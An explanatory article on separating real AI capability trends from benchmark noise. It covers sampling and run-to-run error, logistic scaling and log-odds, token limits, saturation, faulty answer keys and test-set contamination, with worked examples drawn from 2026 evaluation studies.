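# Separating underlying capability trends from noise in the measurement of AI progress

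## What a capability trend is and why benchmark scores obscure it

A capability trend is the persistent rate at which AI systems improve, apart from measurement errors and one-off distortions. Analysts can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In 2026, they disagreed about whether their estimates reflected faster AI progress or changes in the measurements.

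In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was plainly better than its predecessors but that nobody could tell by how much, so the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might have been a statistical artefact. Three of the four measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, show faster progress since about 2024. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argued that a change in the tests at around the same date could explain the faster pace. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

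### Scores, capabilities and the frontier

MMLU, a benchmark from 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions on history, genetics, law and many other subjects. Random guessing gives a score of 25%. According to Lee, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. These scores measure how often each model picked the right answer, but most people who cite them want to know something broader, such as how well a model understands law.

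Lewis divides the inference into two steps: from the measurement to the thing measured (skill at answering questions of this kind), and from that skill to the ability people care about. The second step can fail. In football, for example, a stopwatch measures running speed very well, and faster players are better on average, but footballing ability does not rise in proportion to speed. Lee's complaint about AI benchmarks also concerns the second step. Benchmark tasks are mostly well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas office work depends on other people and its goals may change partway through.

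Most trend estimates follow the frontier, the best result that any model has reached up to a given date. If model *m* has score *y*ₘ and release date *t*ₘ, the frontier at date *t* is

F(*t*) = the maximum of *y*ₘ over all models with *t*ₘ ≤ *t*.

The frontier, meaning the highest score reached so far, can stay level or rise but never fall. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 155.1 in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex followed on 5 February 2026 with scores of 155.0 and 156.2, so only GPT-5.3 Codex moved the frontier. But the 90% intervals around the three scores overlap heavily, so the true order may be different. Taking a maximum also favours scores that are too high by chance: among models of nearly equal ability, the record goes to the one whose score was raised most by measurement error. Frequent small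 releases can also look like faster progress, so Epoch AI repeated its analysis with daily values interpolated between the record-setting models.

The dispute over 2024 centres on a change in how developers train models. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The model's average error on unseen text is called the pretraining loss. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that earns high marks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills models acquire at this stage. A reasoning model is one that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

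A comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows how much the later stage can add. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. An analyst who tracked only pretraining loss would have seen almost no progress between them. However, developers expanded reinforcement learning, used more computation on each answer and had models write out their reasoning, all within a few months, so a faster pace since 2024 would have no single obvious cause.

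### The parts of a score

A score on a benchmark has four parts:

observed score = effect of underlying capability + strengths peculiar to one model or benchmark + systematic distortion + random error

The effect of underlying capability is the score one would expect a model to get on a particular benchmark, given the model's general ability. It depends on the test as well as the model, since the same model may score 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one.

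A model's peculiar strengths are real abilities that don't extend to other kinds of tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gives the example of a model whose mathematics results match a general score of 160, though its overall score is only 155. A model can also be better at some test formats than others. WeirdML, the basis of the one measure in which Epoch AI found no acceleration, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier data with which to detect a change. Whether a peculiar strength counts as noise depends on the purpose of the measurement, since a buyer who wants a model for mathematics should care about the 160.

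Systematic distortion shifts scores in a consistent direction without a matching difference in ability. Scores may be inflated because test questions leak into training data (contamination), or because developers tune their models for well-known tests or publish only flattering results. Errors in the test can lower scores. According to Lee, about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain mistakes, which keeps even an excellent model's score near 93%.

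Random error comes from chance, such as which tasks are in the test and how a model answers on one run, and it can be very large. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate to about eight or twenty hours.

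Averaging over many benchmarks reduces variation that is independent from one benchmark to the next. Suppose a model's particular strengths make its scores vary across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 4 points, and random error has a standard deviation of 3. If the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. The mean of 25 benchmarks then has a standard error of 5/√25 = 1 point, and the mean of 100 has a standard error of 0.5 points. But if some distortion also raises every score by 2 points, the mean will be 2 points too high no matter how many benchmarks are averaged.

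Averaging across benchmarks cancels out a model's particular strengths only if the benchmarks are varied enough. When most of them test code, a model that is unusually good at code keeps its advantage in the average. This matters for Epoch AI's finding because the three measures that sped up lean towards programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically, and developers have deliberately targeted them. Epoch AI warns that the same speed-up may not have occurred in other kinds of work.

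A constant distortion does little harm to the estimate of a trend. If leaked questions add 2 points to scores every year, the measured growth from year to year is still correct. If the inflation grows by 1 point a year, the estimated rate is 1 point a year too high, and if it starts growing only in 2024, it creates a bend in 2024 that doesn't reflect any change in the models. Lewis suspects a similar distortion, because many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the time of the first reasoning models, and a collection of tests that favours the strengths of the newest models will exaggerate their progress. Lewis calls the evidence for this "far from conclusive", but the possibility means that two measures that bend at the same date may share a distortion, and so may not count as independent confirmation.

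### The logistic curve and log-odds

Even a score with no distortion and no random error would not rise in step with capability, because it cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Epoch AI points out that a very bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, and that very good and extremely good models are just as hard to separate at the top. Analysts usually describe the path between the two ends with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

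*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), with *x* = slope × (capability − difficulty)

Here *p* is the expected score, written as a fraction. Difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and slope sets how sharply the score rises around that point. Equal steps in *x* produce very unequal steps in the score:

| *x* | Expected score | Gain from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | |
| −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
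| 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

A model that improved at a perfectly steady rate would seem to race through the middle of this benchmark and then stall.

Converting a score to log-odds undoes the logistic curve. The odds of a correct answer are *p*/(1 − *p*), and their natural logarithm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), equals *x*. A rise from 50% to 55% takes the odds from 1 to 1.22, a gain of 0.20 in log-odds. A rise from 90% to 95% takes the odds from 9 to 19, a gain of 0.75. Both rises add 5 points to the score, but on the logistic assumption the second represents almost four times as much capability. To match it, a model that started at 50% would have to reach about 68%. Intuitively, going from 90% to 95% eliminates half of the remaining errors, while going from 50% to 55% eliminates only a tenth.

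The conversion to log-odds is sensitive to the test's true floor and ceiling. Near the top of a test, a small mistake about the ceiling can outweigh the real difference between models. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, a gain of 0.16 in log-odds. But guessing earns 25%, and faulty questions put the practical ceiling at about 93.5%. Rescaling the scores to that range, with (*p* − 0.25)/(0.935 − 0.25), gives 93.0% and 95.2%. This reasonable correction raises the gain to 0.40, two and a half times the original figure.

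The logistic shape is also an assumption. Lewis notes that other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data about as well, and doubts that every benchmark follows the same form of curve. Log-odds are a better default than raw percentages near the ends of the scale, but equal steps in log-odds may not be equal amounts of capability.

### Better, how much better, and whether the pace has changed

Judging which of two models is better requires the fewest assumptions. Higher capability must tend to produce higher scores, and the gap between the models must be large compared with the measurement errors. The exact shape of the curve relating capability to score does not matter, because any transformation that preserves order gives the same ranking.

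Measuring how much better one model is than another requires a scale with equal units, called an interval scale. Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Few people would assume the same of maths test scores, or conclude that a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is 50% better at mathematics than one who scores 4.

The apparent size of an advance in time horizon depends on the scale used. Lewis reports METR's estimates as 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, this gain of 426 exceeds all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Yet it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2, which managed tasks of about two seconds, and Opus 4.5. The models rank the same on either scale. Lewis takes the result in minutes as a sign that capability does not rise in proportion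 to task length, which seems right, although it does not establish that doublings are the correct unit.

Determining whether the rate of improvement has changed is harder still. The analyst must compare gains among old, weak models with gains among new, strong ones, often on different tests. The units must therefore be equal across the whole range, and any distortions must have stayed constant over time. The choice of scale alone can decide the answer. If time horizons are one, two and four hours in successive years, progress is steady when measured in doublings but accelerating when measured in hours. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so acceleration in its report means faster-than-exponential growth.

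Random error also affects estimates of acceleration more than estimates of gains. If three models are released a year apart and each is measured with an independent standard error of 1 point, the gap between any two has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4 points. The change from one yearly gain to the next is *y*₃ − 2*y*₂ + *y*₁, which has a standard error of √6, or about 2.4 points. If the scores are 140, 145 and 152, the gains are 5 and 7, and the apparent speed-up of 2 points is smaller than its standard error. Longer series help, but false positives remain a problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind Epoch AI's index, describes its test for acceleration as fairly ad hoc, with a high rate of false positives on synthetic data.

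### Who uses trend estimates

Forecasters extend the estimates into the future. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when very capable AI will arrive, has called METR's task-length series the best benchmark available for that purpose.

AI companies use capability measurements in their safety policies. The industry body Frontier Model Forum explains that some developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to build biological weapons. A trend estimate gives some idea of how soon a model may have these capabilities. The pace of progress can itself be a concern, particularly where AI helps to build its successors. AP (2026) reported in November that METR had concluded Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders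 can check little of the basis for this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The newest use is in proposals to pace AI development. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines pacing as choosing how fast development proceeds, rather than halting it completely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version of this to be worthwhile but weaker than other pacing proposals, partly because developers could game the measure. Limiting the level of capability requires only an ordering reliable enough to place a model above or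 below the limit, while limiting the speed of progress would require units that stay equal from one year to the next.

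## Random error and test conditions in a single benchmark score

Two evaluators can test the same model on the same benchmark and get different scores. Part of the difference is random error, and the rest comes from conditions the evaluators chose, such as the prompt, the tools and the amount of computation the model may use. More questions and repeated runs reduce random error, but they can't remove the effect of different conditions.

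### The sample of questions

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its makers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from an unlimited pool, so the score on the sample is an estimate of the model's average over the pool. If a model answers *n* independent questions once each and gets a fraction *p* right, the standard error of its score is

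SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 76.5% to 83.5%. If another model scores about 80% on a separate set of 500 questions, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. The difference must reach about 5 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

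Near the top of a benchmark, the standard error gets smaller in points but larger in log-odds, where it is roughly 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)). For 500 questions:

| Score | Standard error in points | Standard error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| 98% | 0.6 | 0.32 |

A model at 98% has made only ten mistakes, so a few lucky answers can noticeably change its estimated capability.

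Evaluators can compare models more precisely by giving them the same questions, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for others. If the models' results on individual questions have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*ρ* × SE_A × SE_B)

With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the example falls from 2.5 to 1.8 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that a reduction of this size is typical, with the paired standard error of a difference about the same as the standard error of one model's score on many benchmarks.

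Related questions, by contrast, increase the standard error. The reading test DROP has several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may lose several marks. For groups of *m* questions whose scores have a correlation of *r* within the group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). If the 500 questions came in 100 groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, this factor would be √3, and the standard error would rise from 1.8 to 3.1 points. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, but rose by only a tenth on another reading test, RACE-H.

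### Randomness in the answers

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and usually picks each one partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If a model makes *K* attempts at each question and its score is the average,

variance of the score = (*V*_questions + *V*_answers/*K*)/*n*

Here *V*_questions is the variance in the model's chance of success across questions, and *V*_answers is the average variance between attempts at the same question. The basic formula for the standard error includes both when *K* is 1. More attempts per question reduce only the contribution from *V*_answers. In an example from Miller, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes *V*_questions 1/12 and *V*_answers 1/6. With 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points for one attempt per question and 1.6 points for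 four, and no number of attempts can bring it below 1.3 points.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks. They tested three models as coding agents, which work in many steps and use software tools, and ran each configuration ten times. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Small differences early in a run could decide whether the agent solved the task. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a phrase. The model then searched for the faulty code in different places and fixed it in only one of the two runs.

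Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36, if scores vary between runs by the median they observed, a standard deviation of 1.5 points. But all of these runs use the same 500 tasks, so they don't show how much the score depends on the choice of tasks. One agent averaged 34.4%, for which the basic formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, so the choice of tasks accounts for about another 1.5 points, since 1.5² + 1.5² ≈ 2.1². Thirty-six runs could therefore show that one agent is better at these tasks without showing that it is better at programming. Wang criticises error bars based only on repeated runs for this reason, though he also finds that randomness in the answers is usually the larger part of the error when models take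 the same test. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, combining pairing with averaging cut the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Some evaluators try to eliminate the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. In the SWE-bench tests, scores still varied at a temperature of zero, partly because of rounding differences in the computation. The lower temperature also reduced DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% at its recommended setting to 20.4% at zero.

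### Graders, prompts and tools

Graders make mistakes too. If a grader rejects 2% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, a model that is right 80% of the time will score 79.4% on average, and one that is right 95% of the time will score about 93.4%. These errors shrink the gap between the models from 15 points to about 14. Rerunning the test doesn't average out the errors if the grader makes the same mistakes each time.

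An AI grader's inconsistency may add less noise to a score than the agent's own inconsistency. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that a coding agent's scores across five identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Software checked whether the agent completed its tasks, and those results accounted for about 60% of the variance, while the AI judge's marks accounted for less. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16.

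The choice of scaffold can affect a score far more than either kind of error. An agent's scaffold is the software that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points, 63.5% to 31.4%, with a simple scaffold. With the scaffold that DeepSWE-preview's developers had used in training, the scores were almost equal, at 34.9% and 34.4%.

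### Average success and success on every try

Two models can have the same average score but very different reliability. Suppose one model always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, while another has an 80% chance of solving each task. With four tries at each task, the first model solves 80% of the tasks all four times. On average, the second solves 41% (0.8⁴) all four times and 99.8% at least once. Researchers call the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* tries pass@k, and the share solved in all *k* tries pass^k.

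*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured whether models succeed on every try at questions that most people find easy. Its benchmark, which Google researchers published in November, includes counting objects in a picture, reading distorted text and following formatting rules. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that require the same skill. The researchers kept an original only if at least one of five recent models had failed it at least once and at least three of four people had solved it. They then gave 18 models six attempts at every prompt.

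The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. If *c* of the six attempts at a prompt were correct, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*a*,*b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four prompts. If a model makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family, the chance is 1 for three prompts and 5/15 for the fourth, so the family's score is 33% even though 96% of the answers were right.

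| Model | Average success | Success on every try across a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The strict score separates some leading models that the average cannot. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 1 point on average success, which is within the 95% margin of error of about 2 points, assuming the two models' errors are independent. On the strict score, it led by 9 points with a margin of about 7. But the multiplication enlarges small differences, so a 9-point gap isn't necessarily a large difference in ability. The strict score also mixes inconsistency with lack of skill. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts.

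Because the researchers chose prompts that at least one model had already failed, failures on everyday questions are probably rarer. The strict score also has no comparable human figure. Four people attempted each original prompt once, and 90.8% of their answers were right. Grading errors seem to have had little effect. An audit found that only about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been acceptable, although it did not check for wrong answers marked right.

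### Limits on computation

Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. The effect depended on the task. Gemini 4 Carbon lost 42 points on mathematical and rule-following prompts but only 3 on visual ones.

Limits on computation matter even more when a model works on a task for hours. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens an agent may use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the effect of raising that limit by giving six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. Raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, added about 12 points on average, though the sample had only 12 problems.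 The gain was also about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where the usual limit was 64,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual limit was already as high as 16 million tokens, nearly doubling it added only 0.3 points.

The rules for submitting answers also mattered. Models could answer repeatedly and got credit if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the higher limit added 15.5 points when the evaluators told models whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when they did not.

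Higher token limits can also make progress look faster. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports time horizons for hacking tasks, based on an 80% chance of success instead of METR's 50%. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14 hours, and made the trend for models released over the previous year about 60% steeper. A trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months, for example, to about 2.9 months.

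AISI gives two reasons for the difference. Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. These reasons make the direction of the effect credible, but its size is less certain. In May, AISI said the longest task in its set would take a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

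Raising the token limit changes the test conditions, and the resulting difference in scores is not random error. Suppose a model would average 60% over endless runs with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 75% with 50 million. A hundred runs at the lower limit would estimate the 60% average very precisely, but more runs would not bring the estimate closer to 75%, because each figure is correct for its own limit. If evaluators tested last year's models at the lower limit and this year's at the higher one, the higher limit alone could account for up to 15 points of apparent progress.

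Analysts can't correct for this by adding a fixed number of points to old scores, because models respond differently. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of how well models judge scientific ideas, raising the limit from 15 messages to 50 helped Claude models more than GPT models. The safest approach is to run old and new models at the same limits. Evaluators can also measure the effect of a lower limit by replaying finished runs and counting only the successes that came before the cut-off. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did this with a spending cap of $0.80 per attempt. Both scores then come from the same runs, so chance differences between runs can't explain the gap between them.

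Even when every model has the same token limit, more than one rate of progress can be correct. Trends at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens show how quickly models are improving with few tokens and when they can work for longer. If newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, the two rates will differ however precisely evaluators measure them.

### Choosing benchmarks by signal and noise

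A benchmark is more useful for comparing models when the differences between their scores are large relative to the errors. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a ratio. The signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among models trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by the average score. The noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores at the last few saved stages of its training, also divided by the average. If scores range from 40% to 50%, and a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points around the same average, the ratio is 10/0.5 = 20.

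Developers often train small models on several datasets and use the most successful dataset for a large model. This works only if small and large models rank the datasets in the same order. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio explained about 63% of the variation in how often the rankings agreed. Signal or noise alone predicted agreement poorly.

More questions did not always help. Sixteen subjects selected from MMLU had a higher ratio than the whole benchmark and gave slightly better decisions, perhaps because many of the weaker subjects contained faulty questions. Finer scoring often made a larger difference. On a set of mathematics problems, replacing right-or-wrong marking with a measure of the probability the model gave to the correct answer raised the ratio from 1.9 to 88.6 and agreement between small and large models from 51%, about chance, to 90%.

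The models in these ranking experiments were far smaller than frontier models, and many could solve almost none of the mathematics problems, so finer scoring may help less with stronger models. The noise measure also shares the weakness Wang identified in repeated runs, because it uses the same questions at every stage of training. For frontier models, whose training stages are rarely public, an analyst could instead compare the spread of scores with the paired standard error. If leading models score between 88% and 92% on 500 questions, the 4-point spread is about 3 times the standard error of roughly 1.3 points. If they score between 30% and 70% on 100 questions, the 40-point spread is 8 times the standard error of about 5 points, so the smaller test separates them better.

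However, using this ratio to choose benchmarks can bias a trend. The spread between old and new models is widest on the benchmarks where scores have risen most, so an analyst who kept only those would probably overestimate the general rate of progress.

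## Saturation, contamination and other systematic distortions

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't remove a systematic distortion. If 10% of the official answers are wrong, another thousand questions from the same authors will probably have wrong answers at about the same rate. Such distortions often change the shape of a trend, because ceilings limit the newest models' scores most and test questions spread across the internet as a benchmark ages.

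### Floors and ceilings

On the logistic curve, a score rises at a speed of

slope × rate of capability growth × *p*(1 − *p*)

The last factor is 0.25 when the score is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.05 at 95%. Models that improve at a steady pace therefore gain points about five times as fast at 50% as at 5% or 95%. Steady progress seems to stall near the ceiling, and on a new and difficult benchmark it looks like an acceleration as models leave the floor.

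Both effects appear in Epoch AI's results for three mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains competition problems, and FrontierMath is harder still.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath (original version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 91% | 7% | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | – | 6% | 0% |
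| o1-mini, high effort (September 2024) | – | 47% | 1% |
| o3-mini, high effort (January 2025) | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5, high effort (August 2025) | – | 91% | 27% |

GPT-4o and o1-mini scored one point apart on FrontierMath, although o1-mini solved nearly eight times as many of the competition problems. An analyst with only the FrontierMath scores would have dated the improvement about three months too late, to December 2024, when the full o1 model scored 9%.

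Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate, but some recent ones have saturated faster. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks by comparing the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

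*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, and saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is 1 when the five models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to SE. It was at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The share of benchmarks with high saturation was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the increase with age was not statistically significant.

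The finding that nearly half were saturated depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root. For a 500-question test on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88%, this means calculating the standard error as if there were about 22 questions, which gives a standard error of 9 points and an index of 0.82. With all 500 questions, the standard error is 1.9 points and the index is 0.01. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the two methods, the benchmark rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the proportion of benchmarks counted as saturated.

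Akhtar and colleagues also found that longer tests were less saturated. This partly follows from the formula for their saturation index, because more questions reduce the standard error. The index doesn't check whether scores are near the maximum, so a test on which five models tied at 20% would count as saturated. The researchers call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it.

### Wrong answers and rescaling

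Most tests have a floor above 0% or a ceiling below 100%. Suppose guessing earns a score of *g*, and a flawless model could earn at most *m* because some official answers are wrong. A model that can really solve a fraction *k* of the questions then scores about *g* + (*m* − *g*)*k*. Solving for *k* gives

rescaled score = (score − guess rate)/(maximum − guess rate)

If a benchmark has four options per question and its answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, the guess rate is 25% and the maximum score is about 95%. Rescaling so that guessing scores 0% and the maximum is 100% turns scores of 60% and 90% into 50% and 93%. This multiplies every gain in percentage points by the same factor (1/0.70, or about 1.43), so it can't create or remove a bend in a trend measured in points, although it can in one measured in log-odds.

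The guess rate usually follows from the format of the test, but the maximum can be hard to estimate. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) assumed a deliberately cautious 10%. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

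The 2025 analysis had pooled 127 runs of various models and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It estimated that more runs of the same models would never solve more than 70%. Faulty problems probably caused part of this apparent limit. After the correction, scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed mostly the same, according to the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026). A chart that joined the old scores to the new ones would therefore show a jump in June 2026 even if no model had changed.

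*Humanity's Last Exam*, the test of expert knowledge, had similar problems. *HLE-Verified* (2026) audited the test's 2,500 questions, confirmed 668, revised 1,143 and left 689 uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions that had contained errors. A wrong official answer lowers a model's score only if the model gives the correct one, so stronger models lose more marks and the measured trend is too flat.

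Other errors raise scores. OpenAI used AI agents and a human reviewer to audit the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and judged 200 to be broken. If those tasks had been impossible to pass, the maximum score would have been 72.6%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 56 of them. Some tests were too lax and accepted incomplete fixes. Others required details that the instructions never mentioned, which a model might supply by luck or because it had seen the original solution. Rescaling to a maximum of 72.6% would give the best model a score of 111%, so rescaling works only when models almost never pass the broken tasks.

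Errors can also spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro into later benchmarks that reused their questions, sometimes in many variants, so averaging these benchmarks doesn't cancel the mistakes. Statistical screening can find many of them. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that combines statistics with an AI reviewer, and 84% of the questions it flagged in nine benchmarks had real flaws. That figure doesn't measure how many flawed questions the method missed.

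### Memorised questions

Contamination raises a score when a model remembers answers that it could not have worked out. If the model's true success rate is *p* and it has memorised a fraction *c* of the questions,

observed score = *p* + *c*(1 − *p*)

If a model has memorised a fraction *c* of the questions, it would have answered a fraction *p* of those correctly anyway, so memorisation adds only *c*(1 − *p*) to its score. If *p* stays at 50% over several generations of models while *c* rises from 0 to 20%, the score rises from 50% to 60% without any real improvement. If *p* also rises, to 55%, the score reaches 64%, and the measured gain of 14 points is almost three times the real gain of 5.

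Put another way, memorising a fifth of the questions eliminates a fifth of the mistakes. The effect is therefore largest for weak models and hard tests:

| True success rate | Score with 20% memorised | False gain in points | False gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 18 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 92% | 2 | 0.25 |

The formula assumes that the memorised questions are of average difficulty. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones under controlled conditions and fewer copies circulate. If the model would have solved 80% of the memorised questions without having memorised them, the false gain in the first example shrinks from 10 points to 4.

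A model doesn't necessarily memorise the questions in its training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained a small model on 10,000 ordinary examples and three copies each of six entire benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. By the formula, *c* was only about 19%. A third version, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, averaged 61.2%.

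Larger models memorise more. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately inserted test questions into training data. Models exploited the questions more when the models were larger or the questions appeared more often. The amount of leaked material has also grown, according to research cited in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). Larger models and more leakage both tend to raise *c* from one generation to the next, which would make progress look faster than it is. Developers' attempts to filter their training data have the opposite effect.

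### Near-copies and training to the test

Training data can also contain near-copies of test questions, which state the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for near-copies in the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few capable models whose developers publish that data. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They used software to find the passages closest in meaning to each test question, then had AI models judge whether learning to solve the problem in a passage would be enough to solve the test question.

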